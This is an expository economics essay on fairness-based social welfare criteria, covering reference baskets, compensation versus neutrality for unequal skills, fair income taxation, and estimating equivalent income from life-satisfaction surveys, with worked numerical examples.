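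Chapter 4 of *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* gives a partial reply. If a ranking satisfies weak Pareto and ignores Ω, it may fail to choose an equal split even when that split is efficient. For example, suppose Ana and Ben have 15 kilos of rice and 5 of beans to share, and the planner always measures each bundle's worth in equal parts of rice and beans. If each gets 7.5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans, no trade can benefit both. But Ana's bundle is worth 4.33 kilos of each food to her, while Ben's is worth only 3.75 to him. Leximin would therefore give Ben more of both foods, 8.04 kilos of rice and 2.68 of beans, and leave Ana with 6.96 and 2.32, only because the mix suits Ana better.

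Adler does not find this outcome troubling. Ana and Ben have different preferences, so identical bundles may leave them with different levels of well-being. He is right that an equal split has no special status if the goal is equal well-being. But the fairness approach starts from the premise that everyone has a claim to an equal share of resources, which gives an equal split special status.

But the reply does not solve the warehouse problem. A planner who accepts equal claims must still decide which goods people have claims to, and including goods she cannot distribute may change how she distributes the others.

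The difficulty is greater when she compares different countries or periods, which do not share an endowment. One solution is to use one country as the reference. Cato and Fleurbaey cite a 2016 comparison of living standards by Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, who used the United States. They warn that a different reference can change the results.

### Keeping only what many references agree on

A planner who cannot defend a single reference basket may prefer an incomplete ranking. Cato and Fleurbaey propose one based on the set of bundles that nobody in an allocation would prefer to their own. An allocation ranks at least as high as another if its set contains the other's. If people always want more of every good, this ranking gives exactly the judgements that hold for every possible reference basket when the planner compares allocations by their lowest index.

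This criterion never conflicts with either of the two main orderings, although they may rank two allocations as equal when this criterion ranks one strictly higher. With two people, it coincides with the criterion of nested indifference curves that Cato and Fleurbaey derived from transfer among equals, and in larger groups it ranks more pairs of allocations than theirs does.

The justification for the additional judgements is a condition about envy. A person is advantaged if every bundle that she finds at least as good as her own would make someone envious. Under this condition, taking goods from a person who is not advantaged and giving them to one who is should not improve the allocation.

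The criterion settles some conflicts of interest. If Ana has 5.7 kilos of each food and Ben has 4.3, an equal split ranks higher under every basket, even though Ana would lose. If Ana has 5.5 kilos of each and Ben has 4.5, the equal split does not rank higher under some baskets, including the three-to-one basket, so the criterion does not rank the two divisions.

The criterion also leaves the market division and the egalitarian-equivalent division unranked. The market division comes first if the basket has between about 1.4 and 6.6 kilos of rice for each kilo of beans, and the egalitarian-equivalent division comes first otherwise. A planner may not need to choose an exact basket. If she is confident that it should have between 1 and 1.3 kilos of rice for each kilo of beans, she can rank the egalitarian-equivalent division higher. She can rank more allocations if she considers fewer baskets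 reasonable.

The same method works with the Walrasian ordering. Keeping only the comparisons that hold for every possible endowment gives a partial ranking that covers more pairs, because it also takes account of mixtures of the bundles people find as good as their own.

These partial rankings leave gaps, and they also cannot be continuous, because Schmeidler proved in 1971 that a continuous ranking that makes at least some strict judgements must be complete. A very small change to one option can therefore turn a definite judgement into no judgement. Cato and Fleurbaey accept incompleteness to avoid relying on a contestable reference. Sen has also argued that an incomplete ranking is sometimes all we can reasonably expect. Such a ranking is less helpful to a planner who has to choose between two options that it does not compare.

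### Comparable utilities from extended preferences

The main alternative is to measure well-being itself. Adler would replace the index with a function u(b, R), which gives the well-being of someone who has bundle b and preferences R. The function must rank bundles as that person does. It must also be unique, at least up to the unit of measurement, so that we can meaningfully say one person is twice as well off as another. The planner then adds up g(u) across people, where g sets how much priority the worse-off get.

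Adler constructs such a function by building on the economist John Harsanyi's idea of extended preferences. An extended preference compares being Ana, with her bundle and her tastes, to being Ben, with his, whereas an ordinary preference compares bundles for the same person. Murakami and Nagahisa describe extended preferences as the judgements of a hypothetical observer who compares different people's welfare while respecting how each person ranks their own bundles.

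For example, suppose an observer thinks that Ana and Ben are equally well off whenever their endowment-equivalent indices are equal, and that someone with twice the index is twice as well off. If only the unit of measurement is open, the planner can use g(u) = u^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ gives more priority to the worse-off. The planner then prefers the market division if γ is below 2, prefers the egalitarian-equivalent division if γ is above 2, and is indifferent if γ is exactly 2. Unlike leximin, this method lets the planner choose how much priority to give the worse-off.

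Suppose the observer thinks Ana and Ben are equally well off when their figures are equal in the three-to-one basket. The total is the same in both divisions, but only the market division makes them equal, so the planner prefers it for every positive γ. To use Adler's method, she first has to know when Ana and Ben are equally well off, which raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference basket.

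Murakami and Nagahisa treat the endowment-equivalent index and the money metric as extended preferences. In their view, using either means comparing people's utilities through specially chosen utility functions, whereas *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* holds that its index compares resources. The same formula can be used for either comparison, but the justification differs. Under the fairness approach, Ana and Ben tie at an equal split because they have equal claims to the endowment, but for Adler they can tie only if they are equally well off.

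Adler's method would therefore need a way to compare lives that does not merely reflect the observer's own tastes. An observer who enjoys variety might think Ana's life is better, while one with simpler tastes might favour Ben's. If well-informed observers disagreed, the planner would need a reason to follow one of them, or would have to accept an incomplete ranking.

She would also need more than a ranking of lives. People's choices between gambles over different lives could reveal the relative sizes of gains and losses, but showing that one person is twice as well off as another would also require a meaningful zero.

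## Adjusting for unequal abilities and needs

In the examples so far, people could hand over anything they held. Skill and health are different, because a planner cannot take some of a surgeon's talent and give it to a cleaner. The planner can only give more money or other goods to people with less skill or worse health, and has to decide how much more.

Economists who study this question usually start from two aims. The first is compensation, which means that people with the same preferences but different skills or health should end up equally well off, because they did not choose the disadvantage. The second is neutrality between preferences, which means that people with the same skills and health should have access to the same resources, whether they prefer to work longer or to have more free time. Henry de Frahan and Maniquet (2021) describe the general idea as eliminating unjust inequalities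 while remaining neutral towards other inequalities.

Philosophers disagree about what people should be held responsible for. Unlike Rawls and Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen hold people responsible only for genuine choices, not for tastes they did not choose. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and responsibility*, note that the formal theory does not settle this question, because the planner can count any trait as a disadvantage. For instance, if someone gets little out of life because of depression, the planner can treat mental health as another unequal resource.

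The aims can conflict even when money is the only good to distribute. Suppose two people have the same chronic illness, and one would give up €20,000 a year to be cured while the other would give up €6,000. To make each as well off as a healthy person with the same tastes, the planner must give the first €20,000 a year more than their healthy counterpart and the second €6,000 more. Neutrality requires the same gap for both.

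The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs objected to full compensation because if society pays more to people who mind an illness more, it accepts two different valuations of the same handicap. But under a uniform payment, a sick person who minds the illness more is worse off than a healthy person with the same tastes, and a sick person who minds it less may be better off than a healthy person who shares their tastes.

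### High and low skill, work and leisure

The same conflict arises over work. Hanna and Hugo are highly skilled, and each can produce 40 units of goods by working full time. Lena and Luis can each produce only 2. Hanna and Lena are hard-working and would work full time for 4 units of goods, while Hugo and Luis love leisure and would want 8. It is efficient for Hanna and Hugo to work full time and for Lena and Luis not to work, because 2 units would not make up for anyone's effort. Hanna and Hugo then produce 80 units to share.

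Compensation requires Lena to be as well off as Hanna, so Hanna should get exactly 4 units more than Lena in return for her work. Likewise, Hugo should get 8 more than Luis. Neutrality requires Hanna and Hugo to get the same amount, since they have the same skill and work the same hours, and Lena and Luis to get the same amount as each other. Compensation and neutrality therefore conflict, because the gap between the skilled and the unskilled would have to be both 4 and 8.

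Fleurbaey and Maniquet use an example of this kind to prove that no efficient rule can achieve both aims for every pair of people. This explains why, as Pazner and Schmeidler found in 1974, there may be no efficient allocation without envy when skills differ. The no-envy test includes both aims, because it requires equal well-being between people with the same preferences and equal access to resources between people with the same skill.

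The planner can still fully achieve one aim and part of the other. These are four ways to divide the 80 units:

| Rule | Lena (low skill, hard-working) | Luis (low skill, leisure-loving) | Hanna (high skill, hard-working) | Hugo (high skill, leisure-loving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation, reference wage 2 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| Full compensation, reference wage 40 | 19 | 15 | 23 | 23 |
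| Full neutrality, hard-working reference | 18 | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Full neutrality, leisure-loving reference | 16 | 16 | 24 | 24 |

In the first two rows, the planner imagines giving each person a lump sum and letting her work as much as she likes at a common reference wage. The planner finds the lump sum that would make this offer as good for each person as her actual situation, then makes these sums equal. At a reference wage of 2, nobody would want to work, and everyone finds their situation as good as 17 units without work, but Hanna would rather have Hugo's 25 units for the same work. At a reference wage of 40, Hanna and Hugo get the same amount, but Luis would rather have Lena's share. Neutrality therefore holds only between people who earn the reference wage.

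In the last two rows, the planner sets taxes and benefits by skill alone, so that someone with the reference preferences would be indifferent between a skilled and an unskilled person's budget. If the reference is hard-working, Lena is as well off as Hanna, but Hugo is worse off than Luis because 22 units with full-time work are only as good to him as 14 without. If the reference is leisure-loving, Hugo and Luis are equally well off, but Lena is worse off than Hanna.

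Fleurbaey and Maniquet list which versions of the two aims an efficient rule can combine:

| Compensation | Neutrality | A rule that satisfies both |
|---|---|---|
| Between any two people with the same preferences | Only if everyone has the same skill | Equal lump sums at a reference wage between the lowest and highest wages |
| Only if everyone has the same preferences | Between any two people with the same skill | Equally good budgets for reference preferences drawn from the population |
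| Everyone gains or everyone loses when skills change | Only if nobody has any skill | Equal lump sums at a reference wage of zero |
| Only if everyone has one particular set of preferences | An allocation stays acceptable if someone comes to like her own bundle better compared with others | Equally good budgets for those particular preferences |

The second and fourth rules belong to a class that Fleurbaey and Maniquet (1996), in *Fair allocation with unequal production skills*, had already characterised.

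### Complete rankings when skills differ

These rules select the best allocations but do not rank the rest. *Fair social orderings when agents have unequal production skills* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2005) extended the approach to complete rankings that use only ordinal, non-comparable preferences. The rankings must compensate for unequal skills and give people with different preferences equal access to resources.

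One of the orderings puts compensation first. It measures each person's situation by the amount of consumption that would be just as good for her if she did not work, then applies leximin. Among people with the same preferences, reducing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person always counts as an improvement, even if the better-off person loses more than the other gains.

The other ordering gives priority to neutrality. For each person, the planner finds the smallest budget, consisting of a lump sum and earnings at that person's own wage, that would let her be as well off as she is. The planner then values these budgets using a single set of reference preferences and applies leximin to the results.

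With a hard-working reference, the two orderings rank the third row of the first table differently. The compensation ordering ranks it last of the four because Hugo's situation is worth only 14 to him, while the lowest figures in the other rows are 17, 15 and 16. The neutrality ordering ranks it first because everyone's budget in that row is worth 18 under the hard-working reference, while the lowest figures in the other rows are the same as before.

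The choice of reference also affects who benefits. A low reference wage favours people who dislike work, and a high one favours people who like it. Under the neutrality ordering, redistribution from skilled to unskilled people is small if the reference person dislikes work and large if the reference person does not mind it. If the reference person did not mind work at all, Hanna and Hugo would each owe a tax of 19 whether they worked or not. Even if Hugo disliked work so much that he would rather do none, he would have to work almost half the time to pay the tax, with nothing left to consume. Varian and Dworkin objected to this consequence, which Dworkin called the slavery of the talented. The compensation ordering avoids it, because its best allocation never leaves anyone worse off than if they did no work and consumed nothing.

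### A fair income tax

A government cannot usually tax skill directly, because it sees what people earn but not their hourly wage or how hard they work. Someone who earns €20,000 may be a full-time cleaner or a lawyer who works a few hours a week. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) studied what fairness requires of an income tax in this situation.

In their model, people differ in their wages and in their preferences over consumption and leisure. Each person chooses how much to work, given her wage and the tax schedule, which may include benefits as negative taxes. Two fairness principles guide the ranking:

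- A transfer of consumption from a richer to a poorer person is acceptable if they have the same preferences and work the same hours.
- If everyone has the same wage, there should be no redistribution.

These principles, together with the Pareto principle and limits on information, lead to an ordering that compares people by their equivalent wage, the wage at which a person would be as well off as she is now if she could choose her hours freely, paid no taxes and received no benefits. The planner gives priority to the person with the lowest equivalent wage. The second principle helps explain this choice of index. If everyone had the same actual wage and paid no tax, their equivalent wages would all be equal, so the planner would have no reason to redistribute.

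The ordering provides a simple test for tax schedules. Suppose the lowest wage is €10 an hour and full-time work is 2,000 hours a year, so the lowest-paid people can earn up to €20,000. The government is considering two schedules, both of which balance the budget through taxes on higher incomes.

| Earnings | Benefit under schedule A | Average tax rate under A | Benefit under schedule B | Average tax rate under B |
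|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €8,000 | | €2,000 | |
| €10,000 | €4,000 | −40% | €3,500 | −35% |
| €20,000 | €0 | 0% | €5,000 | −25% |

To compare schedules A and B, the planner finds the highest average tax rate that each imposes on incomes up to €20,000 and prefers the schedule with the lower maximum. This maximum is 0% under A and −25% under B, so B ranks higher.

The test works because the worst-off person is always among the lowest-paid. Someone with a higher wage can earn any given income in less time, so she is at least as well off as a lower-paid person with the same tastes. Under schedule A, a low-paid person who works full time takes home €10 an hour. Her equivalent wage is at most €10, because at that wage she could work the same hours for the same money. Nobody has a lower equivalent wage, since everyone takes home at least €10 for each hour worked. Under schedule B, the lowest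 equivalent wage is €12.50. For the test to work in general, the lowest-paid group must include people with all the tastes for work found in the population. Otherwise there might be nobody at the income where the average tax rate is highest.

The best schedule therefore gives the largest benefits to full-time workers on the lowest wage. Lowering the average tax rate by a given percentage costs more at €20,000 than at €10,000, so the benefit has to grow with earnings. People who earn nothing may receive much less, although Lena and Luis would both have been among them.

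This advice depends on everyone being able to earn at least the lowest wage. If some people could not work at all, the worst-off would be those among them who would have been glad to work. For someone who did not mind working, a benefit of €8,000 would be as good as a wage of €4 an hour, and a benefit of €2,000 as good as €1 an hour. The same ordering would then rank schedule A higher, and the best schedule would give people with no earnings as much as possible.

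The advice also depends on the index. Suppose the planner instead compares people by the lump sum that, together with a reference wage of €10, would be as good for them as their actual situation. The worst-off among the lowest-paid are then those who receive the smallest benefit, so she should pay the same benefit at every income up to €20,000 and not tax additional earnings in this range. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2007), in *Help the Low Skilled or Let the Hardworking Thrive*, similarly found that some fairness principles call for exempting incomes below the minimum wage from tax.

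### The utilitarian alternative

The standard theory of income taxation, introduced by James Mirrlees in 1971, maximizes the sum of people's utilities. It usually assumes that everyone has the same preferences and differs only in wages. A low income then indicates a low wage, and an extra euro matters most to those who have least. In Mirrlees's model, the best tax never falls as earnings rise, so people who earn nothing receive the largest benefits, as under schedule A. The fair income tax can reverse this pattern at low incomes, because it treats low earnings due to a taste for leisure differently from low earnings due to a low wage.

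According to *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2018), there is no accepted way to scale the utilities of people who like work and people who dislike it. The chosen scale can lead to redistribution even if everyone has the same wage.

A utilitarian planner may also fail to compensate people in the intended way. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their consumption, minus an amount for each hour they work, and the planner can observe wages. She would give everyone the same consumption but make skilled people work more. Skilled people would end up worse off than unskilled people with the same tastes.

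Some economists combine compensation with a utilitarian view of responsibility. Fleurbaey and Maniquet illustrate the difference this makes with four equally large groups, whose members have a background worth 1 or 3 and make an effort of 1 or 3. Each person's outcome is her background plus any money she receives, multiplied by her effort. The planner has 4 units of money per person to distribute. She could give 5 units to each person with a poor background and 3 to each person with a good one, which would make everyone's outcome six times their effort. Alternatively, she could give hard workers 8 units if their background is poor and 6 if it is good, and give everyone else 2 or 0 units respectively. Everyone who works hard would then have an outcome of 27, and everyone else would have an outcome of 3.

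Both policies fully compensate for background. The second produces a larger total, because hard-working people turn money into better outcomes, but it is not neutral between people who make different amounts of effort.

### Dworkin's hypothetical insurance

Dworkin's auction cannot divide talent or health, so he proposed to ask how much disability insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk and had known their tastes but not whether they would be disabled. The state would then collect the average premium through taxes and pay out the corresponding compensation. For talent, people would know their ambitions but not how much they could earn. Dworkin thought they would buy only modest cover, because anyone who insured for a very high income and turned out to be talented would have to work extremely hard to pay the premium.

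In 1985, the economist John Roemer argued that such a scheme could leave disadvantaged people worse off than if there were no insurance. Suppose Rita will have €50,000 a year and a one-in-two chance of a serious illness. She needs four times as much money when ill to be as well off as when healthy, so €80,000 with the illness is as good for her as €20,000 in good health.

If Rita maximises expected utility, and her utility is the square root of her income when ill and twice the square root when healthy, an extra euro is worth more to her when she is healthy. She would therefore choose a policy that leaves her with €80,000 if she is healthy and only €20,000 if she is ill. In a society of people like Rita, the state would take €30,000 from each sick person and give it to a healthy one.

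Compensation would require the opposite, with €20,000 for the healthy and €80,000 for the sick. Compensation depends only on how Rita ranks combinations of money and health, while the insurance scheme also depends on her attitude to risk. If she had the same ranking but were more cautious, she might keep her income at €50,000 either way or buy insurance that pays out if she is ill. She would come close to full compensation only if she were extremely cautious.

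A defender of Dworkin could reply that Rita's choice was rational and that a fair scheme should respect it. But Rita never actually made the choice, and someone born with the illness never had a chance of getting the €80,000. It seems odd to tell her that she should have less money because she might have preferred it that way before she was born.

The utilitarian sum has the same problem. As Fleurbaey and Maniquet note, Arrow and Sen pointed out in the early 1970s that a utilitarian may give less to a disabled person if she gains less from extra money. If the odds are even, Rita's choice of insurance maximises the sum of her utilities in the two situations, so it leads to the same result. Sen proposed that a person who is worse off than another at every level of income should never receive less.

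### Applications and tests

The approach can include health by adding a reference level of health to the index. In their 2018 survey, Fleurbaey and Maniquet ask which lump sum would be just as good for a person as her actual situation if she had the reference level of health and could work at the reference wage. *Health, Fairness and Taxation* uses ordinal preferences to build an index for people with unequal health, then applies leximin to that index to design income taxes and health subsidies together.

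Surveys suggest that many people share the two aims. According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, a 2012 review by Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert found substantial support for combining compensation for unequal skills with a free market between equally skilled people. But some respondents wanted to increase market inequalities, even those that came from innate talent.

Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021), in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, examined whether priority for the worse-off is compatible with holding people responsible for their efforts. The usual form of priority favours any transfer of well-being to a worse-off person, even if she is worse off only because she made less effort. It also treats people as interchangeable, whatever their backgrounds. They restricted both conditions to reconcile the two views, and compared six versions of equality of opportunity using South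 African household surveys from 2008 to 2017. The versions gave broadly similar results for how the country's situation had changed.

A test with Belgian data found less agreement. Ooghe, Schokkaert and Serruys (2023), in *Fairness gaps for earnings tax design*, consider absolute priority for the worst-off too extreme. For each person, they calculate the lump sum that would leave her as well off as she actually is if she could freely choose her hours at her own wage. Her fairness gap is the difference between this amount and the lump sum she would have in a fair society. The planner can choose how much extra weight to give to people with worse gaps, and how far a fair society would compensate for unequal skills, from not at all, as libertarians would prefer, to fully.

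Ooghe and colleagues estimated the wages and preferences of single Belgians without children and simulated four small reforms. Each reform gave extra income to one group: people without earnings, or the lowest, middle or highest third of earners. The results depended strongly on the degree of compensation for skills, probably more than on the weight given to larger gaps.

They also changed drastically when the model allowed for people who want to work but cannot find a job. A model that assumes everyone can find work treats unemployment as a preference for leisure, so it may treat people as responsible for not working when they had no chance to.

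## Finding out people's preferences and computing the index

A planner who misreads people's preferences, for example by mistaking unemployment for a taste for leisure, can favour the wrong people even if her index is sound. This problem affects every index in the fairness approach, because nobody can directly observe how people rank situations they are not in.

### Equivalent income

Most empirical work uses equivalent income, which is the income that, with all other aspects of life at reference levels, a person finds as good as her actual situation. Suppose that only income y and health h matter, and that the reference level is full health, h*. A person's equivalent income y* is then the solution to

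(y*, h*) ~ (y, h)

where ~ means that she is indifferent between the two. It equals her income minus the most she would give up to be in full health.

| Person | Income | Health | Would give up for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | €30,000 | Chronic illness | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Omar | €20,000 | Full health | €0 | €20,000 |
| Pia | €24,000 | Same illness as Nora | €3,000 | €21,000 |

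Nora has the highest income of the three but the lowest equivalent income. Pia has the same illness and €6,000 less income, but she counts as the best off because the illness matters little to her.

As with reference baskets, the planner needs a fairness reason for choosing full health as the reference. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, offer one. If two people are equally ill, the richer one may reasonably claim to be worse off because she cares more about her health, but she has no such claim if both are perfectly healthy. They therefore approve an income transfer from a richer to a poorer person with the same health only if the two have the same preferences or are both in full health. This condition, together with weak Pareto and contour independence, leads the planner to compare situations by the lowest equivalent income.

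People disagree about which level is best for some aspects of life. An academic and a manual worker, for example, may have different ideal working hours. For these aspects, *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2016) uses each person's own ideal as the reference. The planner can then compare two people by income alone if both have everything they want apart from more income.

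### Choices, stated amounts and satisfaction answers

An analyst can learn about preferences from what people choose, what they say they would pay, and how satisfied they say they are.

Choices have real consequences, so people have a reason to take them seriously. Someone who turns down a better-paid job because it is dangerous reveals something about how she weighs money against safety. But nobody can buy full health, and people make mistakes. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert give the example of a foreigner in London who forgets to look right before crossing the road and is killed, which does not show that he preferred to die. And a choice reveals a preference only if the person had an alternative, as the Belgian study illustrates.

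The analyst can also ask Nora directly how much income she would give up for full health. Her answer gives her equivalent income in one step, and the analyst can ask each person separately. But Nora has to imagine a trade she will never make. Ta, Van Landeghem and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Eliciting public preferences across health and wellbeing dimensions*, used the public's preferences to produce a "value set" for a measure called SIPHER-7. This value set assigns an equivalent income to each combination of health and other circumstances that the measure can describe, so later users do not have to ask everyone again.

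Many large surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, along with questions about income, health, housing and work. An analyst can use the answers to estimate people's trade-offs between these aspects of life, including those that nobody buys or sells. This doesn't require comparing satisfaction across people, which the fairness approach rules out.

Suppose that people's answers fit the equation

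satisfaction = a + b₁ ln(y) + b₂h

where h is 1 for someone in full health and 0 for someone with Nora's illness. The constant a may differ between people, for example because some are more cheerful or have lower aspirations. A person's satisfaction is the same everywhere on one of her indifference curves, so setting satisfaction at (y, h) equal to satisfaction at (y*, 1) gives

y* = y × exp[(b₂/b₁)(h − 1)]

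If b₁ is 0.30 and b₂ is 0.21, the equivalent income of someone with the illness is e^(−0.7) times her actual income, or about half. For Nora, this is the €15,000 in the table. The constant a appears on both sides and cancels out, so her equivalent income would be the same if she were more cheerful and gave a higher answer to every question. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide whether Nora's 3 out of 5 means the same as Omar's.

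Estimating b₁ and b₂ still requires an assumption about different people. With only one survey, the analyst must infer the effect of illness by comparing the answers of sick and healthy people, so she has to assume that the two groups do not differ in aspirations in ways her other variables miss. With several surveys of the same people, she can compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, which removes constant differences in temperament.

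She also has to decide which variables count as aspects of life and which only affect how people answer. In *What good is happiness?*, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008) counted spending, health, housing and unemployment as aspects of life. They left out marriage, although married people were more satisfied, because they assumed that inequalities in private life do not justify redistribution. Education was harder to classify. People may value it, but it may also raise their expectations, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

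### Who counts as worst off

That preliminary study used a Russian household survey from 2000. The satisfaction equation was based on 5,340 people, who rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq adjusted spending for household size and used it in place of income. Their reference levels were perfect health, not being unemployed, and housing of median quality. They then compared the fifth of the population that ranked lowest on each of three measures:

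| Characteristics of the lowest fifth | By spending | By equivalent spending | By satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending | 1,088 | 2,096 | 3,409 |
| Average health, from 1 (worst) to 5 | 2.96 | 2.26 | 2.85 |
| Average housing value | 64,056 | 64,722 | 75,131 |
| Unemployed | 12.9% | 14.4% | 14.2% |
| Average age | 48 | 60 | 47 |
| Widowed | 19.8% | 27.7% | 16.8% |

The people worst off by the equivalent measure are mainly older people in poor health, many of them widowed. They spend almost twice as much on average as the people with the lowest spending, so a programme that targeted low spending would miss many of them. The least satisfied people spend even more, and they are younger, healthier and better housed.

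The groups also overlap less than one might expect. In the study's cross-tabulations, which cover up to 7,845 people, only 48% of the lowest fifth by equivalent spending are also in the lowest two-tenths by spending. Of the 1,715 people who gave the lowest satisfaction answer, 36% are in the lowest fifth by equivalent spending, and 63 people are in the highest tenth. The rank correlation with equivalent spending is 0.64 for health, 0.59 for spending and only 0.33 for satisfaction. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures order everyone identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

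Fleurbaey and his co-authors thought their measure gave quite reasonable results. It seems to identify people with several disadvantages at once, but the amounts are hard to believe. The fifth of people with the lowest equivalent spending have an average of 31, or about 1.5% of what they actually spend. The estimated coefficients imply that an older person without higher education would give up about 98% of her spending to move from the second-lowest health level to the highest, and a similar younger person about two-thirds. One likely reason is that surveys measure spending imperfectly, which makes its effect on satisfaction look too small and the money value of health look too large. The ranking may be more reliable than the amounts, but overvaluing health also affects it by moving sick people down.

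In *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015) repeated the comparison using a Russian survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 1995 and 2003. They again found that spending, satisfaction and equivalent income identify different groups as worst off.

In their 2016 paper, Decancq and colleagues extended the period to 2005 and added wage arrears to the list of disadvantages, since Russian employers in the late 1990s often failed to pay on time. To find out how much of the inequality in equivalent income comes from differences in preferences, they recalculated everyone's equivalent income as if all Russians had the same average preferences. Measured inequality fell substantially, partly because people in poor housing tended to belong to groups that care more about housing (rank correlations between −0.32 and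 −0.39, depending on the year). A standard index that gives housing the same weight for everyone would not capture this.

Results from Germany, a richer country, are similar. Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, used a 2010 survey of about 20,000 people to compare five measures: income, life satisfaction, equivalent income, a composite index with the same weights for everyone, and a measure based on people's attitudes to risk. Less than 1% of people were in the lowest tenth on all five, compared with the 10% expected if the measures had agreed perfectly.

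The choice of measure can also change judgements about whole economies. Decancq and Schokkaert applied equivalent income to European survey data for 2008 and 2010, and found that growth in well-being looked very different once they included other aspects of life and gave weight to inequality. The most recent addition to the literature, *Growing old in rural America* (An, Chin and Miller, 2025), studies economic well-being and health late in life and cites Fleurbaey's earlier work on health and wealth.

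These studies show that the choice of measure matters a great deal in practice. They cannot test whether equivalent income correctly identifies the worst off, because there is no independent record of who they are. The case for using it depends on the fairness argument and on how well people's preferences are estimated.

### Differences within groups

The formula above gives everyone the same trade-off between income and health. To let preferences differ, analysts estimate separate effects for different groups. The 2008 study distinguished people only by age and education. The 2016 study used four yes-or-no traits: living in a rural area, being under 33, being male and having higher education. These traits give 16 groups, and everyone in a group has the same estimated preferences.

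The data clearly contradict the assumption that all Russians have the same preferences. Unemployment, for instance, reduced satisfaction most among older, highly educated men, and young women gave health relatively little weight. But people also differ within groups. Suppose Nora and Pia belong to the same group, whose members would on average give up a third of their income to be cured. The analyst would assign Nora an equivalent income of €20,000 and Pia €16,000. Their true equivalent incomes are €15,000 and €21,000, so the estimate reverses their order.

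Analysts cannot detect such errors from the satisfaction data alone. The 2008 equation explains about 23% of the variation in people's answers. Fleurbaey and his co-authors attribute the rest to aspirations, mood and similar influences, which they exclude from the index. Some of the unexplained variation may come from individual preferences that the group averages miss. Adding more groups helps only up to a point, because smaller groups give less precise estimates. Decancq and colleagues kept only the group differences that were statistically significant at the 10% level.

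The type of satisfaction question matters too. According to *Does going beyond income make a difference?*, a comparison of income and equivalent income in the European Union, Defloor, Verhofstadt and Van Ootegem tested this in 2017 with data on Flemish adults. When they used different satisfaction data, the overall ranking of individuals changed little, but the profile of the worst-off changed somewhat. The change in the worst-off is a particular concern for a planner who uses leximin.

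### Preferences adapted to deprivation

People often get used to their circumstances. Fleurbaey and his co-authors compare an average Icelander, who has a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of $36,510, with an average inhabitant of Sierra Leone, who has a life expectancy of 41.8 years and an income of $806. If both have adapted, they might report the same satisfaction. A planner who compares satisfaction would then call them equally well off, even though both would probably prefer the Icelander's life.

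Equivalent income deals with this kind of adaptation, because lower aspirations change only the constant a, which cancels out.

Adaptation can also change the trade-offs themselves. Suppose Pia would have given up €12,000 to be cured when she first became ill, but would now give up only €3,000 because she has forgotten what good health is like. Her equivalent income has risen from €12,000 to €21,000 without any improvement in her health or income. The index treats this rise the same way whether she has learned to live well with her illness, in which case the new figure may be right, or has merely stopped hoping for a cure, in which case it hides a real disadvantage.

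Fleurbaey and his co-authors accept that poor information or questionable social customs can distort preferences, and they ask the planner to respect only the preferences she has no reason to consider flawed. They add that satisfaction levels are a poor tool for correcting the flawed ones. This seems right, but it leaves the planner to decide which preferences are flawed, and she may easily confuse a flawed preference with one she does not share.

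Repeated surveys of the same people do not fully solve the problem either. They remove constant differences in temperament, but if someone's aspirations fall as her health declines, her satisfaction will fall less than it otherwise would. The analyst will then underestimate how much health matters to her.

### When people have no settled preference

So far, we have assumed that each person has a single figure in mind. Research in behavioural economics suggests that people's answers often depend on presentation, such as which option is the default or whether a change looks like a gain or a loss. People who have been ill all their lives may not know what full health would be worth to them.

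Fleurbaey and Schokkaert deal with this by using a cautious definition of preference from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. An analyst may conclude that a person prefers one option to another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. This can leave many pairs of options unranked, in which case equivalent income becomes a range instead of a single figure.

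Suppose Nora would always refuse full health with an income below €12,000 and always accept it with an income above €18,000, but in between her answer depends on how the question is worded. Her equivalent income then lies between €12,000 and €18,000. Pia's range is €17,000 to €22,000. Quentin, who has the same illness and has never been healthy, has a range of €10,000 to €25,000. Omar is in full health, so his equivalent income is still exactly €20,000.

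Fleurbaey and Schokkaert describe three ways to compare such ranges:

- The planner ranks two people only if their ranges do not overlap. Omar is better off than Nora, since €20,000 is above her upper limit, but the planner cannot rank Nora against Pia.
- Under the safety principle, if more information about one person might reveal that he is worse off than the other, the planner treats him as worse off. She then compares lower limits, which puts Quentin below Nora and Nora below Pia.
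- Under a more careful version, one person ranks above another only if neither of her limits is lower and at least one is higher. Pia is still better off than Nora, but the planner no longer ranks Nora against Quentin.

The same approach can rank whole societies. If the planner accepts the conditions that led to equivalent income, she must prefer one situation to another whenever its lowest lower limit exceeds the other's lowest upper limit. This rule leaves some pairs of situations unranked. She can get a complete ranking by comparing all situations by their lowest lower limit, which still satisfies the conditions, including a version of the careful safety principle.

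Safety is a sensible aim if a planner's worst mistake is overlooking someone in a terrible situation. But it also gives priority to people whose preferences are hard to measure. Quentin counts as worse off than Nora only because the analyst knows less about him. If the analyst learned that his true figure was €24,000, he would be the best off of the four.

### People who misreport to gain

A respondent to a large satisfaction survey has little reason to lie, because one answer among thousands hardly changes the estimate for her group. She would have more reason to lie if the planner measured each person's preferences separately to avoid the problem of group averages, because people who said they suffer more from an illness would then receive more money.

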